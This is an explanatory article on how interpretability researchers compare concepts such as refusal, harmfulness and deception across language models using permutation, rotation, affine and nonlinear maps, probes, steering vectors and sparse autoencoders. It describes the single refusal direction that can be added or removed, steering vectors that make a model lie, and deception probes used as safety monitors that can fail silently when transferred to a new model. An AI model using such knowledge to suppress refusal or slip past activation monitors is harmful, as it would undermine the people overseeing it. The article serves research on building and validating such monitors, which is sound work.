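# When two AI models share a safety-relevant concept: permutation, rotation, affine and nonlinear maps compared

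## Features, directions and maps between two models

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that studies the computations inside a neural network. Much of the safety research in this field involves looking for internal traces of particular concepts, such as whether a language model is about to refuse a request, whether a statement in its input is true, or whether its answer is deceptive. Researchers often find such a trace in one model and something similar in another, then conclude that the two models share the concept. That conclusion depends on how they match the two models' internals, and different ways of matching can give different answers.

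### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. The length of this vector is the model's width. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activations that researchers study most lie in the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that entry in the vocabulary. Each layer then makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from other tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at the token itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding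 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding. Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input or upcoming output that a model represents internally, such as "this request is harmful" or "the reply will be a refusal". Researchers often model a feature as a direction in activation space, and the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts this way. If so, projecting an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and shifting the activation along it changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

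Refusal is the standard example. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, averaged the residual-stream activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They computed this difference at many layers and token positions and kept the vector that controlled refusal best. When they added it to Gemma 7B's activations during a question about the health benefits of yoga, the model declined to answer and called yoga potentially harmful. They ran the search separately in 13 models, which produced 13 refusal directions, each in its own model's coordinates.

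The linear representation hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that every feature is a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists days of the week and months of the year as known counterexamples, because some models arrange them in a circle. The weak version is only that some features are directions, which is a much safer claim but very hard to refute, since a single example makes it true. Even the phrase "the refusal direction" is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions with a large common component.

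### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a feature from a model's activations. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation and the weights w and offset b are fitted to labelled examples. For a refusal probe, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused them and fits w and b to separate the two groups. Probes are usually graded by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A probe that does no better than chance scores 50%. A high AUROC shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it.

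A steering vector v is a vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. The activation h becomes h + a·v, where the number a sets the strength. The vector r above is a steering vector for refusal.

People often use a probe's weights as a steering vector, or the reverse, because both are lists of the same length. This is risky because the two can point in different directions. Suppose harmful requests raise coordinates 1 and 2 of an activation by one unit each, on average, but coordinate 2 also varies widely with prompt length. A good probe puts most of its weight on coordinate 1, because coordinate 2 is noisy, while the difference of means, (1, 1), weights both equally. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between a noise-adjusted probe and the plain difference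 of means in three models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

Both tools need someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

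h ≈ b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_M·d_M

The d's are the dictionary vectors, and training pushes nearly all of the f's to zero for any given token. A researcher then looks at the texts on which an entry is active and gives it a label, perhaps "apologetic refusal". The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used SAEs with 32,768 entries for Pythia-70m, a small research model of width 512. Dictionaries are made this large because, according to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The entries an SAE learns can also depend on its training run. Lan and colleagues cite earlier findings that a notable share of entries are specific to the SAE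 that learned them.

### Why a comparison needs a map

Refusal directions from two models often have different numbers of entries, so they can't be compared entry by entry. For example, Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304 and Gemma-2-9B a width of 3,584. The two models also differ in depth, with 26 and 42 layers.

Equal widths would not help much, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Take a working model and rotate its stream, replacing every activation h with Qh, where Q is a rotation matrix. Then change the weights to suit. Each matrix W_out that writes to the stream becomes Q·W_out, and each matrix W_in that reads from it becomes W_in·Qᵀ. Since QᵀQ is the identity,

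(W_in·Qᵀ)(Q·h) = W_in·h

and every layer receives exactly what it received before. (The normalisation steps between layers need a small adjustment first.) The outputs are identical, yet coordinate 17 now holds a mixture of what many coordinates used to hold. Two models that start training from different random weights have no reason to settle on the same axes.

In practice the axes are not completely arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates stand out in trained transformers, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the common training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. But an axis that stands out in one model need not match any axis in another. Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that a probe trained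 directly on one model's activations cannot be reused unchanged on an independently trained model, since even residual streams of equal width can use different axes.

Every comparison needs a cross-model map, a function from one model's activations to another's. The usual method is to run the same texts through both models, record the activations at a chosen layer of each, and fit a function that predicts one set from the other. The choice of layers and texts matters. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fix a layer in the first model and use the layer in the second whose activations correlate best with it. Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps on neutral text without concept labels, so a transferred direction can work only if both models already encode the concept along directions that the map matches up.

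A researcher can use a map to transfer a steering vector from model A to model B. To apply A's probe to B, the researcher usually maps B's activations into A's space and scores them there. Bakker and Louizos use a variant that maps both models' activations into a third space. They describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of 300 or 600 anchor examples. Both models process the same anchors, so their lists of angles can be compared entry by entry.

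The map between two models could be a rotation, an affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant shift), or a neural network. A comparison's transformation class is the set of maps it allows.

### Five claims in one sentence

"Both models have the same deception feature" can mean at least five different things. The examples in the table are invented.

| Claim | What it asserts | Example |
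|---|---|---|
| Component | One unit or dictionary feature in A corresponds to one in B | SAE entry 4,102 in A and entry 911 in B are active on the same lies |
| Geometry | Concepts stand at the same angles and distances in both models | The deception and refusal directions are 70 degrees apart in A and in B |
| Readout | A probe from A works in B after mapping | A's deception probe separates B's lies from B's honest answers |
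| Intervention | A steering vector from A has the same effect in B after mapping | The vector that makes A lie also makes B lie |
| Information | Both models' activations determine the concept's value, in whatever form | Some decoder, however complicated, can detect lies from either model's activations |

The information claim is the easiest to satisfy. An activation that preserved the whole prompt in scrambled form would satisfy it for every property of the prompt. A successful readout implies the information claim, because a probe cannot recover through a map what the activations do not contain, but the information can be present even when the readout fails. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict the correct answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The probes averaged 89.1% AUROC on the models they came from and 72.5% on other models, even though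 each model contained the information. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the same procedure gave 99.4% and 99.2%, so the gap between the two claims depends heavily on the task.

In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, affine maps also tended to preserve readout better than intervention. Probes transferred between models with an affine map kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance, while steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs. Although this tendency was consistent, the results for nine of the twelve individual pairs were inconclusive by the criteria the two researchers had fixed in advance.

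The component and geometry claims are logically independent. Two models' features could pair perfectly while the angles between those features differ considerably, or the models could share the same overall arrangement divided into different dictionary entries. Lan and colleagues propose something close to the second case, which they call "analogous feature universality". In their account, SAEs may learn different features while the spaces those features span remain similar up to rotation. Their test pairs features that are active on the same tokens, drops those without a plausible partner, and compares the arrangement of the pairs. High similarity therefore applies only to the features that could be paired.

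This kind of ambiguity can arise even within one model. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that Arditi and colleagues use their refusal vector in two ways. When they add it to activations, its length matters, but when they remove it, only its direction does. Both interventions work, but "the refusal direction" refers to two different mathematical objects, and a second model might match one but not the other.

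### What depends on the difference

Google DeepMind has already added probes to live deployments of its Gemini models, as described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). When developers replace a monitored model, they normally have to collect labelled activations from the new one, choose a layer, and fit and validate a new probe. Reusing the old probe would save most of that work, and it requires only the readout claim to hold. Bakker and Louizos found that their transferred probes kept, on average, at least 85% of the above-chance performance of probes built on the target model, but transfer failed for some tasks and some models. Those failures matter more than the average for a safety monitor, because an operator without labelled data from the new model may not notice them.

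A safety probe is easier to reuse when the new model is derived from the old one, because the new model inherits the old one's coordinates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a safety probe that transfers without adjustment from a base model to models distilled from it. The map between the models is the identity in this case, even though the distilled models' safety directions have rotated away from the base model's.

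A developer who wants to change the new model's behavior needs further evidence. Even if a deception probe works on the new model, suppressing the mapped direction may not make that model honest.

The other practical use is generalising from one closely studied model to models in general. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* gives a reason to do this carefully. It compares how models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters judge which of two numbers is larger. Qwen models use a consistent set of localised attention heads. In other families, the relevant information appears much earlier and is spread over many components, even though the models behave similarly on the task.

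### Strong and weak universality

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that analogous features and circuits (groups of features and the weights that connect them) form across models and tasks. Their evidence came from image models, where they found curve detectors in four different networks, and they described it as anecdotal. If the hypothesis held in full, they wrote, researchers could catalogue features once, in a kind of periodic table. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

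*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis. Under the strong version, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under the weak version, models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The paper's experiment favoured the weak version. Small networks trained on operations such as addition modulo 113 and the composition of permutations consistently learned one general algorithm, but the building blocks they used varied with the random seed. Because these were tiny networks trained on exact mathematical tasks, the result shows that strong universality can fail, but not how far it fails in large language models.

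For larger models, the debate has centred on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that increasingly capable models converge on a common geometry. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that model width and depth had inflated many earlier similarity scores. After correction, models still agreed on which examples are close neighbours, but there was little evidence that they agreed on the overall geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes this split between local and global agreement. In its tests on vision and language models, agreement about which examples are related held up at both scales, while agreement about exact distances was much weaker. On either account, the claim of a common geometry has less support than the looser claim that models relate the same things to one another. Yao and colleagues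 argue that the hypothesis has no settled truth value until its proponents specify which transformations count as a mere change of description.

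## What permutations, rotations, affine maps and nonlinear maps preserve

Two models' activations are the same up to a transformation class if some map in the class turns one set of activations into the other. This works as a notion of sameness only if the class is a group. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) gives the conditions: the class contains the map that changes nothing and the inverse of each of its maps, and applying two of its maps in a row gives another map in the class. Then if model A matches B, B also matches A, and if B also matches C, A matches C.

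Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, call one class stricter than another when it is a proper subset of it. By that definition the main classes form a chain, from strictest to most flexible:

identity ⊂ permutations ⊂ rotations ⊂ invertible linear maps ⊂ affine maps ⊂ bijections

### From the identity to arbitrary bijections

Suppose first that both models have the same width d.

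The identity, h′ = h, is a class with one member. It suits a model and its close descendants.

A permutation, h′ = Ph, reorders the coordinates, or units, of the activation. The matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and 0 everywhere else. Each unit of A corresponds to exactly one unit of B, and the two take the same value on every input.

An orthogonal map, h′ = Qh with QᵀQ = I, is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, though researchers often call both "rotation". Since (Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x·y, the map preserves dot products, and therefore lengths, distances and angles. It does not preserve individual units, because each new coordinate can mix all the old ones. This is a serious loss when the axes themselves have a meaning. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of word embeddings with an axis that runs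 from "dark" to "bright".

Researchers often allow uniform scaling and translation alongside rotations. Scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number, which changes lengths but not angles. Translation adds the same vector t to every activation, which preserves distances but changes the angle between two activations as seen from the origin. Translation does not affect a feature direction computed as a difference between activations, because t cancels in the subtraction.

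An invertible linear map, h′ = Ah, where A is any square matrix with an inverse, can also stretch and shear the space. Adding a shift t makes it an affine map, h′ = Ah + t. Angles and distances generally change, but straight lines stay straight, parallel lines stay parallel and midpoints stay midpoints. If the harmful and harmless versions of many prompts all differ by the same vector v, after the map they all differ by Av. If a flat boundary separates two groups of points before the map, one will also separate them afterward, so a linear probe can still tell them apart.

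A bijection, h′ = φ(h), only has to be reversible, meaning that it sends different activations to different points and reaches every point in the target space. It can otherwise bend, fold and scatter the space freely. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that bijections can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

A bijection does preserve information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) starts from the data-processing inequality, which states that no function of an activation can carry more information about a concept than the activation itself. Applying this to φ and then to its inverse shows that the activations on both sides carry equal information about the concept. By the same reasoning, if no two sentences produce the same activations in the language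 model BERT, those activations contain exactly as much information about any grammatical property as the raw sentence does. Measuring information therefore cannot show whether a model has made a property easier to extract.

A match between two models is a stronger finding when the class of allowed maps is strict, because fewer maps could have produced it, but a property of one model's activations is more robust when it holds under a flexible class. Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the largest group of maps under which it still holds. For example, the claim that two concepts lie in a common plane holds under every affine map, while the claim that they are 70 degrees apart holds only under rotations, shifts and uniform scaling.

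### Refusal and harmfulness in two dimensions

A hypothetical model A has two units, one for refusal and one for harmfulness. The refusal direction is r = (1, 0) and the harmfulness direction is u = (0, 1), so the cosine between them is 0.

Model B is a copy of A with its activations rotated by 45 degrees. Refusal now points along (0.71, 0.71) and harmfulness along (−0.71, 0.71). Their cosine is still 0 and their lengths are still 1, so the geometry claim holds exactly. The component claim fails because both of B's units respond to both concepts, so B has no refusal unit however its units are renumbered.

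Model C is a copy of A whose activations have gone through a shear:

M = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], which sends (x, y) to (x + 2y, y)

Refusal stays at (1, 0), but harmfulness moves to (2, 1). The cosine between them is now 2/√5, or about 0.89, and the angle has shrunk from 90 degrees to 27. Because M is invertible, a linear probe can still read from C anything that a linear probe can read from A, even though, judged by cosine alone, refusal and harmfulness look unrelated in A and nearly identical in C.

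### Why steering vectors and probes move differently

A steering vector is a displacement. Adding v to an activation h in model A moves the corresponding activation in C from Mh to M(h + v) = Mh + Mv, so the matching steering vector in C is Mv.

A probe is a rule for computing a score, and it has to give the same score after the map as before. That requires a new weight vector w′ with w′·(Mh) = w·h for every h, and the only solution is the inverse transpose:

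w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw

If the map also includes a shift t, the probe's offset changes from b to b − w′·t.

In the example, A's refusal probe is w = (1, 0), and the formula turns it into (1, −2). In C, this probe gives refusal, at (1, 0), a score of 1 and harmfulness, at (2, 1), a score of 2 − 2 = 0, the same scores that A's probe gave. If a researcher instead treats the probe as a steering vector and maps it with M, it stays at (1, 0) and gives harmfulness a score of 2, twice the score of refusal. A monitor built this way would report refusals whenever a request was harmful, even if the model was about to comply.

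The researcher would make the opposite mistake by adding the correct probe (1, −2) to C's activations as a steering vector. In A's coordinates, this adds M⁻¹(1, −2) = (5, −2), which raises refusal by five units and lowers harmfulness by two.

A rotation Q changes probes and steering vectors in the same way, because the inverse transpose of Q is Q itself. If the map also includes a uniform scale s, they still turn together, but the steering vector's length is multiplied by s and the probe's is divided by s. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting probes into steering vectors stays valid under all invertible linear maps, except the useless rule that converts every probe to zero. A useful conversion therefore requires choosing an inner product, which defines which directions count as perpendicular.

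*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reviews one such choice, the "causal inner product" of Park and colleagues. This inner product makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, and it links each concept's direction among the model's output vectors to its direction among the activations. Yao and colleagues cite an objection by Golechha and colleagues that directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular by default, and that rescaling the data can bring them even closer to perpendicular. Perpendicular concepts are therefore weak evidence that the model learned to separate them.

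The output layer of every language model illustrates the two transformation rules. The model scores each candidate next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token, so each token's vector acts as a probe. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) transforms the token vectors by a matrix and the activations by the inverse transpose of that matrix, which leaves the dot products unchanged. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of rules to define when two models have equivalent representations.

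Whether a method finds matching directions in both models can also depend on the class of map. Recomputing the difference of means from C's activations gives exactly Mr, because averaging and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then averaging. A refitted probe can differ from the one carried over from A, even though the two models are perfectly matched, because most fitting procedures penalise long weight vectors and the shear changes which weight vectors are long.

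### A concept that only a nonlinear map makes readable

Take four activations (a, b), where a and b are each +1 or −1, and let the concept be "a equals b". It is true at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can read it. A probe w₁a + w₂b + c that scored both true points above zero would satisfy

w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0

Adding the two inequalities gives c > 0. Both false points must score below zero, so the same argument gives c < 0, a contradiction.

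An affine map cannot help, since a linear probe applied after an affine map is just another linear probe on the original points. But the map (a, b) → (a, ab) solves the problem at once. Its second coordinate is +1 when a equals b and −1 when it does not. On these four points it is a bijection, because multiplying the two new coordinates together recovers b. (On the whole plane, flipping the sign of the second coordinate wherever the first is negative has the same effect.)

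If the original points are model A's activations and the new ones are model B's, both models contain the same information, but only B represents the concept linearly. A researcher who allowed nonlinear maps could successfully apply B's probe to A's mapped activations, and might wrongly conclude that A also represents the concept linearly, when the map had computed that linear representation.

Steering has a related problem, because a single steering vector in model A corresponds to an input-dependent change in model B. Changing b from −1 to +1 in A means adding (0, 2), whatever the value of a. In B, the same change means adding (0, 2) when a is +1 and (0, −2) when a is −1.

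### Which claims each class supports

Suppose a map from one of these classes sends A's activations exactly to B's for every input. The table lists which claims then follow, where v is a steering vector and w is a probe.

| Class | Component | Geometry | Readout | Intervention | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes, same unit | Yes | Yes, with w | Test v | Yes |
| Permutation | Yes, after renumbering | Yes | Yes, with Pw | Test Pv | Yes |
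| Rotation | No | Yes | Yes, with Qw | Test Qv | Yes |
| Invertible linear or affine | No | No | Yes, with (A⁻¹)ᵀw | Test Av | Yes |
| Bijection | No | No | Not with a linear probe | No single vector to test | Yes |

No entry in the intervention column is "yes", even for the identity, because a map between activations doesn't show how later layers use them. Suppose refusal and harmfulness always rise and fall together on ordinary text. A's later layers could use refusal while B's use harmfulness, and the difference would go unnoticed until someone added r by itself, which would change A's behaviour but not B's. The map supplies a candidate vector, and only an experiment on B can show whether it works.

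The component column is about units. SAE features are directions rather than units, so they can survive more kinds of map. We can carry an SAE over from one model to the other by multiplying every dictionary vector by A and adjusting the encoder to compensate, and each entry is then active on exactly the same tokens as before. But Yao and colleagues point out that SAEs are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, which only rotations and shifts leave unchanged. An SAE trained from scratch on sheared activations therefore has a different target and could learn different entries, even when an affine map relates the two models perfectly.

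### Models of different widths

No linear map between models of different widths has an inverse. A matrix from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B has 2,304 columns and 3,584 rows. Its outputs span at most 2,304 dimensions of the larger model's space, leaving at least 1,280 that it cannot reach. A linear map in the other direction sends at least 1,280 dimensions to zero, along with any feature that lies entirely within them.

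Without an inverse, the inverse-transpose rule is unavailable. The usual way of transferring a probe does not need it, because a separately fitted map V carries B's activations into A's space:

w·(V·h_B + s) = (Vᵀw)·h_B + w·s

where s is the shift. The result is a linear probe on B with weights Vᵀw. A steering vector going from A to B still needs the forward map W. Readout and intervention tests on the same pair of models can therefore depend on two different maps, one of which may be much better than the other.

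Fitting in both directions matters even when A and B have the same width, because a regression from A to B is not the inverse of a regression from B to A. If two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.8, the regression slope is 0.8 in each direction, so mapping a value across and back shrinks it to 0.64 of its original size. Thobani and colleagues fit maps both ways for every pair they compare and average the scores.

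The other classes also need adjusting when the models have different numbers of dimensions. For rotations, researchers either reduce both models to the same number of dimensions or append zeros to the narrower model's activations, as *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) does. Appending zeros preserves the angles and distances between the narrower model's activations. For permutations, some units in the wider model must be matched to the same unit in the narrower one. Nonlinear bijections between spaces of different dimension exist, but none is continuous, so an ordinary neural network cannot compute one.

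### What a flexible map can fit by chance

An affine map has d + 1 adjustable numbers for each output coordinate: d weights and one offset. Each example gives one equation in those numbers. The map can therefore fit d + 1 examples exactly, whatever their targets, as long as the input points do not all lie in one flat subspace of fewer than d dimensions.

In two dimensions, an affine map can fit any three points. In the four-point example, if we leave out (−1, −1), the formula a + b − 1 equals ab at the other three points. At (−1, −1) it gives −3, but the true value is +1. A researcher who had only the other three points would be misled into finding an exact affine match between the two models, even though no affine map fits all four.

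For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, the corresponding number is 4,097 tokens, or a few pages of text. An affine map can fit that little data perfectly even if the targets are random noise. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for similarity scores. If a score is unaffected by invertible linear maps, and the models are at least as wide as the number of examples, it gives the same value for every pair of full-rank representations, so it can't distinguish similar models from unrelated ones.

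More data helps, and more flexible classes of map need more of it. When Williams and colleagues compared convolutional image networks, their estimates needed more inputs to stabilize for linear maps than for stricter classes. The standard safeguard is to score the map on examples not used to fit it. Thobani and colleagues fit their maps between simulated networks on 80% of 10,000 images and report accuracy on the rest. Even then, the result applies only to inputs like those tested, since two models can match on encyclopedia articles but differ on jailbreak attempts.

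A second safeguard is to shuffle the data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* breaks the pairing between the two models' activations, so that A's activation for one text is matched with B's for another, and recomputes the similarity many times. Only a score above nearly all the shuffled ones counts as evidence. If the researcher searched for the best pair of layers, the shuffled runs must include the same search, because the best of many scores can be high by chance. A model with 32 layers and one with 42, for example, have 1,344 possible pairs.

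Neither safeguard addresses the problem in the "a equals b" example. The map (a, b) → (a, ab) would pass any held-out test and beat any shuffle, because it is correct. But the map itself performs the computation that appears to be in model A. A useful control here is to compare the model with a simpler source of the same information. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much BERT's activations reveal about each word's part of speech, then did the same for embeddings that ignore the surrounding sentence. BERT's activations revealed more in only five of eleven languages.

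### Which measure goes with which class

Many papers report a single similarity score without naming a transformation class, but the score implies one, which is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged. In the formulas below, X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and every column has mean zero.

Soft matching compares models up to a permutation of their units. When the models have equal width, it pairs the units one to one so that the paired activations are as similar as possible. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extend this to unequal widths by giving X and Y the same total weight, divided equally among the units in each. The method then matches the weight in X to the weight in Y so that matched units are as similar as possible overall, and a unit may split its weight among several others. Khosla and Williams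 use three small networks to show why matching each unit in X to its most similar unit in Y can mislead. Two of the networks have nothing in common, yet both match the third perfectly because it is larger and contains a match for each of their units. Matching units to a large SAE dictionary risks the same error.

Procrustes distance goes with rotations. It is the distance that remains after the best rotation:

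min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

The basic version of Procrustes distance changes if one model's activations are scaled up overall, but the angular version described in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) does not. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, for suitably normalised activations, Procrustes distance limits how much the outputs of linear decoders trained on the two models can differ on average.

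Centered kernel alignment (CKA) goes with rotations and uniform scaling. It compares the models' tables of similarities between inputs, and its linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same result after any invertible linear map, and after any invertible affine map if the means are removed. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate best, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A common variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which activations vary least. A shear can change which directions it discards, so Klabunde and colleagues list SVCCA with the rotation-based measures.

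The table compares the four points (a, b) with their images under the three maps used above. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the Procrustes score is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance.

| Measure | 45-degree rotation | Shear M | (a, b) → (a, ab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching (mean correlation) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes (cosine) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
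| CCA (mean correlation) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The shear gets a slightly higher soft matching score than the rotation because it leaves one unit unchanged, while the rotation mixes both. A low soft matching score therefore does not show whether a rotation would have matched the models perfectly. In the last column, all four measures fall to 0.50, although the map has lost no information.

Scores between 0 and 1 also need to be compared with a chance level, which differs between measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives a chance level for CKA of roughly the width divided by the number of inputs, for unrelated activations whose variance is spread evenly over all dimensions. This is about 0.1 for a width of 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. Another measure is the fraction of each input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models share. Its chance level is about 0.001 on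 the same data and does not depend on width.

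## Permutations and rotations: evidence from separately trained models

Some reorderings and rotations of a transformer's weights leave its outputs unchanged. If two separately trained models differed only by one of these, every geometry claim and every component claim about neurons would hold between them. Real models are not related this simply, and researchers disagree about how much of the mismatch comes from the models and how much from the tools used to compare them.

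### Exact symmetries of the weights

The simplest symmetry is in the MLP, which computes W_out·σ(W_in·h), where σ acts on each neuron separately. Reordering the neurons with a permutation P has no effect if W_out undoes the reordering:

(W_out·Pᵀ)·σ(P·W_in·h) = W_out·σ(W_in·h)

This works because σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). Rotations lack this property. For example, let σ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let z = (1, −1). Applying σ and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), while rotating first and then applying σ gives (1.41, 0). The axes of neuron space therefore matter to the computation, and permutations are the natural class for comparing neurons.

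McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, lists the other symmetries of a small ReLU transformer. A neuron's input weights can be multiplied by any positive number if its output weights are divided by the same number. Attention heads can trade places, because the layer simply adds up their outputs. Within a head, one rotation can turn the queries and keys together, since only their dot products matter, and another can turn the values if the output matrix compensates. (The rotary position encodings in many current models restrict the rotation of queries and keys.)

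The residual stream can be rotated too, once the normalisation steps are dealt with. Before a layer reads the stream, a step called RMSNorm divides the activation by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Rotation does not affect the division, because it preserves length, but it does interfere with the gains, which stretch particular coordinates. The remedy is to fold the gains into the next matrix. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains, W_in·G replaces W_in, every gain becomes 1, and the rotation is then exact. (Pythia models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. The matrices that write to the stream can absorb that step.)

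These symmetries hold for a finished model, but training can still favour some axes. Plain gradient descent has no preferred axes, because rotating the gradient rotates the step. Adam does, because it rescales each coordinate separately, making the first step about the same size in every coordinate with a nonzero gradient. A gradient of (1, 0) produces a step proportional to (1, 0). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71) makes the step proportional to (1, 1), with the same constant, so it is 41% longer. Gains have a similar effect, because changing a single gain can amplify one coordinate but not a diagonal direction.

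However, both mechanisms work the same way on every coordinate. If Adam and the gains completely determined the axes, two training runs would have the same axes in a different order, perhaps with some signs flipped. If they had no influence, the runs would differ by a random rotation, because the usual random starting weights are distributed the same way in every direction. Comparing separately trained models can show which case is closer to the truth.

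### Matching neurons one to one

Researchers first looked for matches between individual neurons. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained image networks of the same design from different random starting weights and paired neurons whose activity was correlated. Some neurons had a close match in every network, while others had none. Groups of neurons often spanned the same low-dimensional subspace in two networks even though the individual neurons differed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had consistent counterparts.

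The component claim therefore fails for the large majority of neurons. The models could still share most of their concepts, because a concept can be spread over several neurons. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes SAE features learned from the neurons of a small language model. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of the features, and a group of two to ten neurons for another 4%. The other 92% were spread over many neurons. Two models could share such a feature without having any neuron in common, so later work compares SAE features instead.

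### SAE features vary even within one model

How well SAE features match within a single model is a useful baseline for comparing them across models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. Both SAEs work in the same coordinates, so no cross-model map is needed. Only the order of features in each dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

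An SAE has two vectors for each feature. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector is the dictionary entry that the SAE adds to its reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, two SAEs with 32,768 entries, trained on one MLP of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs with different random seeds reduced the unshared fraction only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the other eight.

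Many of the unmatched features were meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test rated that description as accurate. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. If a feature like this is missing from a second model's SAE, the model itself may still represent it.

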